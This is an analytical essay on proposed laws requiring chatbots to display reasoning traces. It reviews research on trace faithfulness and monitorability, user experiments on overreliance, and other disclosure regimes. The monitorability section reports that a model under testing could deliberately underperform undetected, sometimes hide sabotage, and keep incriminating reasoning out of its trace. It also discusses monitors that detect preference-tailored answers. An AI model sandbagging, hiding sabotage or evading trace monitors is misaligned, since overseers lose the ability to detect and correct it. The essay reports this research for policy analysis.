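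Their main evidence comes from models they trained on mazes, the correct routes and the steps of A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route. A program could check every step of the traces these models wrote, which is impossible with R1's pages of loose English. The validity of a trace was only loosely related to whether the route was correct. The researchers then trained models on traces that belonged to different mazes. These models found routes about as well as those trained on the right traces, and accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed the two kinds. The models apparently benefited from a consistent pattern in the text, regardless of its meaning.

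A model trained only on mazes is very different from a chatbot, but the group found something similar when it trained Llama and Qwen language models to answer questions. Models that learned from incorrect traces with correct answers did better than those that learned from correct traces. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that users should decide whether to trust an answer by checking the answer itself. On their view, a law requiring a panel labelled "Thinking" would force companies to make a claim that the evidence doesn't support.

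### What an imperfect trace can still reveal

Other experiments suggest that the text of a trace helps determine the answer in at least three current language models. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used questions whose answers included a particular item over 99% of the time. When the researchers inserted a hint against the item into the trace, two Qwen models included it in fewer than 15% of answers, and R1 included it in 26% or 44%, depending on the hint. These results are compatible with the hint experiments, because a trace can affect an answer and still omit something else that affected it.

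The usual defence of traces is that they can be useful without being complete. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that a monitor who reads traces will miss some misbehaviour, as every other known method of oversight does, but still recommend investing in the approach. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both this paper and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The two papers are compatible because a trace can fail to explain how a model reached its answer and still reveal a plan to cheat.

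OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. The benefit was much smaller when Gema and colleagues tested how well an AI monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, could detect answers tailored to a user's preference. With the traces, it scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect detection. The traces added at most 0.02 to the score when the preference came from the user, and nothing measurable when it came from a tool. Traces seem to help most when the model has to plan its misbehaviour in writing, and least when a preference subtly influences the answer, which is the kind of influence consumers are more likely to encounter.

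How useful a trace is also depends on how many traces the reader has. Suppose the electronics shop's instruction to favour its own brand changes 20 of every 100 recommendations, and appears in the trace in 70% of those cases and in no others. Fourteen customers could then find the instruction in their traces. The other 86 would find nothing, although the instruction had changed the recommendation for six of them. For a customer who finds nothing, the risk that the instruction changed the recommendation falls from 20% to about 7%. If the instruction appeared in the trace in only 25% of those cases, the risk would fall to about 16%, which would hardly justify reading the trace.

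An examiner with 1,000 of these traces would find 140 mentions at the higher rate and 50 at the lower one, and either number would expose the practice. The percentages are invented, and rates from quiz hints should not be applied to shop instructions. But in general, a mention is good evidence of an influence, while the absence of a mention gives a single user only weak evidence that there was none.

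### What a summary keeps

A summary can omit information that the trace contains. If traces mention an influence 70% of the time and summaries keep half of those mentions, users see it mentioned 35% of the time.

A summary can also be wrong. In the travel example, it might change "Probably, assume yes" to "I confirmed that the group ticket covers three people". That would be worse than leaving the point out, because the traveller would see no reason to check.

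Companies have disclosed little about how often summaries misdescribe a trace or leave out something important, and there is still no good public estimate. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, the safety report released with the model, describes training the summarizing model to avoid disallowed content and checking summaries for text copied from the training data. A summary could avoid both problems and still misdescribe the trace. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that hidden traces were more detailed than the summaries companies provided, but a summary isn't flawed just because it is shorter.

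Errors of this sort are easier to deal with than an unfaithful trace. An examiner can compare a summary with its trace and see that "assume" has become "confirmed". There is no similar original to compare the raw trace with, so an examiner can only change the inputs, as in the hint tests, and infer what the trace leaves out. A law can therefore sensibly require summaries to match their traces, but a duty that traces match the model's computation would be much harder to enforce.

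### Reasoning that never becomes text

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which performs one round of calculation. The number of layers, called the model's depth, limits how many rounds it can perform in sequence before it produces a token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that even the best models can't solve a complex problem in one pass through the layers, so they need written notes. Traces are informative in large part because of this limit, and a model that can do more in one pass can write less of its reasoning down.

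Recurrent depth, also called looping, lets a model do more computation before it produces the next token by running the same layers several times. A model that runs its 32 layers twice does as many rounds of calculation as a model that runs 64 layers once. The extra rounds produce numbers that nobody can read as text.

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used this technique. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that it applied to only part of the model. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research organisation Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could later increase the looping massively and destroy its ability to monitor traces (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026). His colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared that future models might reason almost entirely without text.

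OpenAI disputed the report, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reproduces a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write out its intermediate steps on long problems. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka pointed out that looping does not by itself suppress the trace, and that making a model bigger also lets it do more between tokens. The main remaining worry is that developers could increase the number of loops much more easily than they could build a far deeper model.

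OpenAI confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published when the model came out on 3 September, reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. The overview also describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and reports no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text. It supports the claim that Astra's traces became less revealing, but it doesn't mention recurrent depth and so doesn't establish why.

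The trend has causes other than looping. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models can solve more problems without a trace as they get better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also help a model control what its trace contains. OpenAI expects traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

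A display requirement could therefore reveal less each year about how answers were reached. A more capable model might handle the traveller's question in one pass and write only "Group ticket, 90 against 96". The recommendation would still depend on the assumption that everyone travels on all four days, but no trace would contain it. The company could comply in full by displaying every word the model wrote. To secure a fuller trace, a legislature would have to regulate how companies build their models, which is a much bigger step than regulating what they display.

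### Which questions a trace can answer

A trace is more useful for checking the reasoning it contains than for determining what caused the answer. It can show a wrong sum, a misread request or an assumption the user can correct, and these corrections are worth making whether or not the trace fully explains the answer.

| User's question | Raw trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model assume about my trip? | Shows the assumptions it wrote down, possibly not all of them | Shows those the second model kept |
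| Is there a mistake in the working? | Often shows it, though the answer may not depend on that step | May show only the method |
| Did it really check three pharmacies? | May say so wrongly; a log of its searches is better evidence | The same, with an added risk of error |
| Did the shop's instructions affect the advice? | A mention is good evidence that they did; silence proves little | Silence proves even less |
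| Would I have got different advice if I were older? | Cannot establish this | Cannot establish this |

Answering the question about age would give the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested for credit profiles. To answer it, someone has to ask the model again with a different age and compare the answers, preferably several times, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Users can test anything in their own messages this way without seeing a trace, but they can't test the shop's hidden instruction, which only the shop or somebody with access to its system can remove.

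## What people do when they see an AI's reasoning

A reasoning trace helps only users who open it, understand it and act on it. Researchers have tested each step in experiments since 2025. The main danger they look for is overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong or when the user had better information.

To detect overreliance, researchers measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose a reasoning panel makes people accept ten more of every hundred right answers and ten more of every hundred wrong ones. This would help users of a very reliable chatbot and hurt users of an unreliable one, but neither group would be better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A panel improves people's judgment only if it widens the gap between the two rates.

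### How many people look

There is no good public data on how many users open a reasoning panel, only the Gemini team member's remark that very few of the app's users read the thoughts.

An experiment with links gives a rough idea of how often people look at supporting material. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 American adults answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance. Four of the replies included links to sources. 189 participants never clicked on a link, and 45 clicked in all four cases. More people might open a reasoning panel, since that takes less effort than reading another website. But these participants were paid to answer questions, unlike ordinary chatbot users.

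Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an AI classifier to sort users' replies in 98,007 real conversations, mostly with ChatGPT and other large commercial chatbots. When the chatbot had made a claim that could be checked, users asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Otherwise, they carried on without visible doubt, although some may have checked elsewhere.

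Some of these records included reasoning text, but they don't show whether displaying it makes users more careful. In one collection, reasoning text was associated more with disputing an answer than with asking for support, and in the other the reverse was true. The records also contain no clicks, so they can't show whether people open reasoning panels. Participants in the experiments below were shown the reasoning, so the results describe people who see it rather than everyone who uses a product that offers it.

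### How readable traces and summaries are

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate reasoning texts that accompanied five questions and answers. One group of 25 read raw traces from DeepSeek's R1, and another 25 read summaries of those traces, each under 100 words and written by a second model. The table gives some of the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

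| Statement or question | Raw trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 |
| There were no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 |
| How frustrated, stressed and annoyed were you? | 4.58 | 2.04 |

The summaries were much easier to read than the traces. Participants also thought the summaries had fewer gaps, even though a second model had made them by leaving out parts of the traces. People apparently judge whether an explanation is complete partly by how smoothly it reads. A company could therefore satisfy its users with a summary that omits an assumption they needed to see.

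Some researchers have tried to make the full trace easier to use instead of replacing it. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to divide R1's traces into phases, such as exploring a solution and checking it, and to briefly summarize each one. Readers could click on a phase to see the original text. The study tested two versions of this display and the plain trace with 18 people. One participant compared the plain trace to "a book without chapters". Participants gave better accounts of the model's strategy with the new displays, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of them to the plain trace.

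The displays did not help participants judge whether the answer was right. Participants judged correctly in 17 of 18 cases with the plain trace, and in 17 and 16 of 18 with the two displays. The questions were probably too easy to show a difference. One was how many hair clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, which most adults can work out without a trace.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a format in which users could check each step separately and correct a mistake without starting again. Users rated it more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but these ratings don't show that people reach better decisions. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Schelhorn and colleagues as evidence that displaying traces can improve how people work with AI.

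Readers can also understand every sentence of a trace and still misunderstand how the model used the text. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), participants saw one step of a trace and chose which of four earlier steps it depended on. Their choices differed greatly from the dependencies the researchers found in the model. A step may seem to follow from the one just before it when the model drew on a much earlier one.

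### Judging answers that people cannot check

People often ask a chatbot a question because they can't answer it themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to recreate this situation with problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry, but they could rarely solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

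The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four saw the answer with either the raw trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation with arguments for the answer, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. The table shows the results converted into counts for 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers as a share of those accepted |
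|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 30 | 27 | 47% |
| Raw trace | 38 | 27 | 42% |
| Summary | 33 | 26 | 44% |
| One-sided explanation | 37 | 29 | 44% |
| Two-sided explanation | 34 | 23 | 41% |

These counts come from the paper's acceptance rates. The paper's tables differ slightly, and using another one would change the summary's 33 to 32.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the raw trace accepted about eight more right answers per hundred and no more wrong ones, so on these figures it helped them. People who saw a one-sided explanation accepted more of both. According to the abstract, traces and one-sided explanations both make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, but the figures support this only for one-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues also report that traces increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.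 But that share was highest among people who saw only the answer. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right from wrong without any explanation.

Any of these differences could be due to chance. Each group of 25 made about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. With numbers that small, two groups can easily differ by up to 14 percentage points by chance, and the true margin is wider because each person made several judgments. The two-sided explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 47%, well inside that margin. The raw trace raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75%, only just outside it. Detecting a seven-point difference reliably would have required at least 200 people in each group. The study can rule out very large effects, such as a trace that makes people reject nearly every wrong answer, but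 it can't establish which of the five formats is best.

The researchers also made the AI wrong half the time, so that people who trusted it blindly would often be misled. A consumer chatbot is usually much more reliable on everyday questions. If an AI were right 95 times in 100 and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would accept 57 right answers and 3 wrong ones with the answer alone, 71 and 3 with the raw trace, and 64 and 2 with the two-sided explanation. The raw trace would look best for ordinary questions, and the two-sided explanation for questions where one mistake could do serious harm. People would probably adjust to a more reliable AI, but the example shows why a result from a test with many errors may not carry over to a product with few.

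The benefit also depends on how many users open the trace. If one in twenty did, and those users judged eight more answers per hundred correctly, the average gain across all users would be 0.4 correct judgments per hundred answers.

Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants found the one-sided explanation most helpful, rating it helpful 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the raw trace. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote that explanation after R1 had answered, so it was not a record of R1's reasoning.

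Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the raw trace helpful and 36% when they did not. They judged 56% of the answers correctly in the first case and 67% in the second. A convincing trace could make people less careful, but people who already believed an answer may also have been more likely to call its trace helpful. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

### When the user knows something the AI does not

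The traveller in the ticket example may not know the fares but does know when the flight lands. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people stop using such knowledge. The researchers registered the plan for their 752-person experiment in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

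Participants acted as hiring managers and judged 40 invented candidates, after studying ten past decisions. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI both had scores for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also received a score for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI did not have this score. Participants made an initial decision about each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct one.

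Some participants saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while others saw brief or extensive reasoning. The extensive version followed three lines of reasoning to the same recommendation, and the brief version stopped after one.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, same information | Agreement with AI, participant knew more | Accuracy gained from the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
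| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants in every group used the personality score and made better decisions with it. But those who saw reasoning went along with the AI on about four more candidates per hundred and benefited less from what they knew. Both effects were statistically significant but modest. Shortening the reasoning did not noticeably reduce agreement with the AI, so a law requiring summaries instead of full traces might not avoid the problem.

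The smaller gain may partly reflect a higher starting point, since reasoning slightly improved accuracy when participants and the AI had the same information. It does not by itself show that people who saw reasoning made worse final decisions. The agreement figures are better evidence of overreliance, because participants agreed more with the AI even though they knew it lacked the most important score.

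The study's result also applies more to summaries than to raw traces, because Chen and colleagues rewrote reasoning from Google's Gemini in a streamlined form, as commercial products do. The result may not hold for a long, hesitant trace that participants find tiring to read.

In one experiment, participants were told exactly what the AI was missing, but seeing its reasoning still drew them towards its recommendation. This casts some doubt on the idea that a display should list what the model assumed or did not know. However, every participant received the warning, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

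### Finding a mistake in the reasoning

People are fairly good at finding mistakes when they are asked to look for them in a subject they understand. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 American undergraduates ten AI solutions to school mathematics problems, with errors planted in nine of the solutions. One group read the solutions as ordinary text, while others used interactive formats, such as a diagram that connected each quantity to the calculation that used it.

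Readers of the ordinary text correctly judged 73.5% of the solutions as right or wrong, compared with 80.6% to 85.6% in the interactive groups. All of these scores are below the 90% a student would have got by marking every solution wrong, so a better test is whether students found the faulty step. They did so 66.1% of the time with ordinary text and 85.2% with the diagram. Layout can therefore help readers find errors when they are able to do the sums themselves.

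*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared how much people liked each format for presenting reasoning with how well they found errors planted in the reasoning. It tested six formats on 50 people. The table shows the three most popular.

| Format | Preferred by | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
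| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The format with a plan was the most popular by a small margin (13 people chose it and 11 chose plain steps), but it was far from the best for finding errors. The study gives little reason to think that people prefer worse formats, but good reason not to treat popularity as evidence that a format works. If a company defended its summaries with a satisfaction survey, a regulator could reasonably ask for a test of error detection as well.

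The plain reasoning in this study had only about four steps, far fewer than many raw traces. Its success shows that simple text can work well when it is short, but isn't evidence that people could find one bad step in thousands of words of trial and error.

The kind of mistake also matters. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about a moral situation presented in a picture and text. Some of the reasoning was sound, but in other cases the researchers had removed an important premise, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

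| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing premise | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers can see a contradiction on the page, but they have to think of a missing premise for themselves. Some participants may also have thought the premise too obvious to state. Participants who missed an error of any kind trusted the AI nearly as much as those who had read sound reasoning.

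This is a serious problem for a display requirement, because unfaithful traces also typically leave something out. If a trace or summary omitted the electronics shop's instruction, customers who read it might end up more confident in the recommendation than if they had seen only the recommendation.

Wording also affected how closely people read. Park and colleagues found that people reported errors 40.5% of the time when the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt", and 50.4% of the time when it used cautious ones such as "might". Their trust in the AI hardly changed. A summarizing model that changed "probably" to "clearly" could therefore make mistakes harder to notice without increasing users' trust.

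Displayed reasoning can also influence people when there is no right answer to check. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants discussed their habits and feelings with a chatbot. Some saw no thinking before the reply, while others saw thoughts that emphasised either emotional support or expertise. The type of display affected how empathetic the chatbot seemed and how much people trusted it. A company could use such text to make its product seem better, whether or not the text shows how the chatbot produced its reply.

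### Sources, contradictions and opposing arguments

Some additions to an answer seem to make people more careful. In their experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues showed people answers with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave reasons the answer was supposedly correct. They resemble the confident summaries that some products display, but they were not reasoning traces.

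| Added to the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When participants received both, they accepted wrong answers about as often as when they received neither.

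Explanations also made participants less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. They said so 71.4% of the time when Theta gave a correct answer without an explanation, and 28.2% of the time when it included one. This matters for chatbots because asking again is often the easiest way to uncover a mistake.

Sources helped most when people opened them. When the AI gave a wrong answer, participants who clicked on a link ended up with the right one 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful in general, so the links probably don't explain the whole difference. Unlike a reasoning trace, though, links give users evidence from outside the model.

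Participants also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3%). In one case, Theta said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and these arose by accident, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

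This finding gives supporters of raw traces one of their better arguments. Raw traces contain second thoughts, such as "Wait, does the group ticket cover three people?", which a summary may remove. If doubts and contradictions warn people about bad answers, the summary could be more dangerous. But in the exam study, people who read R1's raw traces accepted just as many wrong answers as those who saw no traces. A contradiction is much harder to spot in a long trace about physics than in one short paragraph about Brazil. A model may also hesitate many times on its way to a right answer, so hesitation isn't a reliable sign of a wrong one.

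A two-sided explanation gives readers reasons to doubt an answer as well as reasons to accept it. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted 57 of every 100 answers, whether they saw the answer alone or with a two-sided explanation. Of those 57, 34 were right when people saw the explanation and 30 when they didn't. People became slightly better at choosing which answers to trust without becoming more trusting overall, which is what one would want from a display.

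So far, only one small study supports two-sided explanations, and the improvement it found could be due to chance. Two-sided explanations also differ from what supporters of display usually ask for. A model can write arguments against an answer without access to the trace, so a company could provide them while keeping its traces secret. But users would learn about a shop's hidden instruction from these arguments only if the model that wrote them had access to the instruction and mentioned it.

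### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether participants could check the answer themselves. Undergraduates can redo a sum in a school mathematics problem, so the displayed steps show them where to look. The exam participants mostly could not check the answers, so they had to judge whether the reasoning sounded right. In the hiring task, participants had the information they needed, but it was not in the AI's reasoning, so reading that reasoning more carefully could not have revealed what the personality score implied.

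Zhou and colleagues asked students to find the faulty step in solutions, most of which had one. Chatbot users get no such instruction and encounter errors less often, so they would probably miss more errors than the students did, even in reasoning they could follow.

The texts also differed greatly. The four-step solutions that Lim and colleagues tested, the streamlined reasoning in the hiring study and R1's raw traces could all appear under the label "Thinking" in a chat app. Lawmakers who treated them as equivalent would be using evidence about one to justify displaying another.

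Chen and colleagues suggest that specialists might resist the AI because they are confident in their own knowledge, or trust it more because its reasoning uses the language of their field. In the exam study, participants who said they knew how to solve a problem judged 80% of answers correctly when shown only the answer and 64% when shown the raw trace. For problems participants could not solve, the figures were 47% and 59%. A long trace may distract people who know how to solve the problem and give some guidance to those who don't, but very few judgments came from the first group.

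Everyday questions often combine these situations. The traveller can check the assumption about four days of travel and look up the ticket price, but may not know whether the group ticket has other conditions. The most useful display might be a short list of assumptions the traveller can correct, with a link to the fare table. None of these experiments compared such a list with a trace, a summary and the answer alone. A legislature that wanted to require a display could ask companies to run that comparison on their own products, with enough users to detect a small difference, and to record who opened the panel.

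## What disclosure rules in other markets have achieved

Legislatures have long required lenders, doctors, restaurants and food makers to give their customers information, so these markets provide decades of evidence on how companies behave under disclosure laws. The experiments on AI reasoning are short, and none of them shows this.

### Disclosures that few people read

The best-known case against disclosure rules is *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), by the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred disclosure duties, and reviewed studies of how well such duties work. They concluded that the duties regularly fail because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it properly, and people must read, understand and use it.

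Some of the evidence concerns people who had strong reasons to pay attention. In one large study of breast cancer patients, fewer than half understood survival rates and fewer than a fifth understood recurrence rates, although the patients considered both important. In another study, researchers told patients how health plans paid their doctors, first by post and then in phone calls with repetition and quiz questions. Most still couldn't answer more than half of the questions correctly.

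Most people don't read disclosure text online. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the web browsing of 45,091 American households for a month. Among those who appeared to be shopping for software from 66 companies, only one or two in 1,000 opened the licence agreement for at least a second. The published version (2014), which covers 90 companies, has the same result.

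An unread disclosure can still mislead people. *Disclosure*, a review of research on disclosure rules by Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), cites one study in which fewer than 3% of consumers read website privacy policies and another in which 75% thought that having a policy meant a site protected their privacy. Users who never open a reasoning panel might similarly trust a chatbot more because it has one.

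Ben-Shahar and Schneider's review reports that sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell after nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States, although people who cut down on one fatty food often ate more of another. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, nevertheless wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Their 2010 claim that disclosure fails regularly but not inevitably fits the evidence better than the 2014 one.

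Their criticism is also about standard information that every customer receives. A reasoning trace is more relevant than a software licence because it is about the user's own question. But a customer would have to read the licence only once, while a new trace comes with every answer.

### How long a trace takes to read

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, calculated how much time Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. The policies of 75 popular sites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. From web traffic data, they estimated that the average user visited 1,462 sites a year:

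1,462 policies × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

McDonald and Cranor estimated that reading the privacy policies of the sites a person visits would take about 40 minutes a day. The number of sites is the least certain part of the estimate, because the data covered weeks and months rather than a whole year. Skimming would save only some of that time. When McDonald and Cranor asked people to find a company's street address in its policy, they typically took over six minutes.

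The same calculation works for a reasoning trace. One of 15,000 tokens, which is long but realistic, contains about 11,000 words at 0.75 words per token. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies put the average speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute:

15,000 × 0.75 ÷ 238 ≈ 47 minutes

The table compares this trace with a shorter trace, a summary like the one in OpenAI's guide, and the terms of Apple's iTunes store. Those terms are 15,000 words long, according to Whalen's *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*.

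| Text | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning summary | 75 | 19 seconds |
| Trace of 400 tokens | 300 | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| Trace of 15,000 tokens | 11,250 | 47 minutes |
| iTunes terms | 15,000 | 63 minutes |

A trace full of sums and false starts would probably take longer to read than ordinary prose of the same length. Reading one 15,000-token trace a day would take more than 280 hours a year, more than McDonald and Cranor's total for privacy policies.

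McDonald and Cranor also valued the time spent reading, at a quarter of the average wage for an hour of leisure ($4.48 in 2008) and twice the average wage for an hour at work ($35.86). At those rates, the long trace costs about $3.50 to read at home and $28 at work. Someone choosing a train ticket would rarely save that much by finding a mistake, but someone about to move their pension might. Short traces cost almost nothing to read, so reading time is an objection only to displaying long ones.

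### Sellers who make information harder to use

A company can publish everything a rule requires and still keep customers from using the information. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) studied small shops that sold computer memory through Pricewatch, a website that ranked their offers by price, lowest first. At first the ranking used the item price alone, and it became common for shops to list a memory module at $1 and add $40 for shipping at checkout.

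Pricewatch then limited the standard shipping fee to $11 and displayed it beside the price. Some shops left the space blank or gave a range, and one said that orders with standard shipping might take two weeks to arrive. Pricewatch later ranked offers by their total price, which seemed to work for customers who were happy with the slowest delivery. Meanwhile, shops used a cheap, poor-quality module to attract customers and then steered them towards better and more profitable ones. One shop's order page preselected several extras, which buyers had to find and remove.

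These tactics appear to have raised profit margins. For the lowest-quality modules, a 1% price rise would have cut a shop's sales by about 20%. Under a standard formula for a shop with a single product, the profit margin is one divided by this sensitivity (1 ÷ 20, or 5%). Ellison and Ellison estimated on this basis that margins might be only 3% to 6%, but the firm that gave them its records averaged about 12%.

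No law required shops to list their prices on Pricewatch, and the website could change its rules whenever shops found a way around them. A legislature usually can't react that quickly, so a loophole in a display requirement, such as letting a few bare headings count as a summary, might stay open for years.

Complexity can also hide the most important feature. *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (Célérier and Vallée, 2017) analysed the text of the payoff formulas for 55,000 investment products that European banks sold to households between 2002 and 2010. The products advertised a headline rate that investors would earn only in the best case, and the rest of the formula set out what would happen otherwise. According to a 2015 draft by Célérier and Vallée, products with more complex formulas offered higher headline rates and more often exposed investors to losing all their money.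 Investors had the formula, but its complexity made the attractive rate easier to see than the risk. An AI product could cause the same problem if it showed a confident summary on the screen and left an important assumption in the middle of a long trace.

Cookie banners show what can happen when a rule requires a notice and leaves companies to design it. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens and colleagues, 2020) found that only 11.8% of the banners it examined on popular British websites met a minimal set of requirements drawn from European law. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Website owners had a financial reason to leave the button out, since they earn more from visitors who agree to tracking.

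Even a clear and honest disclosure can do harm. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore ran experiments in 2005 in which advisers helped other people estimate quantities such as the value of the coins in a jar. The people estimating earned money for accuracy, but some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their interest, they gave more biased advice. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough and ended up worse off than people who received no disclosure.

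The researchers call this moral licensing, in which an adviser who has given a warning feels less responsible for what follows. In a later survey, people judged exaggeration less unethical when the person being advised knew about the adviser's bonus. Loewenstein and colleagues also describe experiments in which people felt pressure to follow advice they trusted less, because refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when people could decide in private.

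This pressure should be a smaller problem for AI, because chatbot users normally decide in private and probably worry less about offending a machine. Moral licensing could still affect the people who write a chatbot's instructions. Once the electronics shop knows that customers can read "shop wants own brand first" in a panel, its manager might feel free to push the brand harder. A rule against favouring worse products would prevent this, whereas one that banned only undisclosed preferences would not. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) urge policymakers to decide which problems need a real regulatory response before turning to a disclosure rule.

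### Rules that changed what companies sold

For many years, Los Angeles restaurants were the standard example of successful disclosure. From 1998, restaurants in the county had to display a card with a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that diners responded to the grades, that restaurants became cleaner, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. They also found that inspectors had distorted some grades.

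The health result did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reanalysed it with better data in 2019. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness would have fallen anyway. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. Diners may still have preferred restaurants with an A, but there is no longer good evidence that the grades kept people out of hospital.

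The evidence on trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease, is more encouraging. American food makers have had to list them on labels since 2006, and many changed their recipes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that blood levels of trans fats in white American adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. Local bans and bad publicity also contributed to the decline. The labeling rule gave companies a clear target, because a product with less than half a gram per serving could list zero. Shoppers who never looked at the label also benefited from the new recipes.

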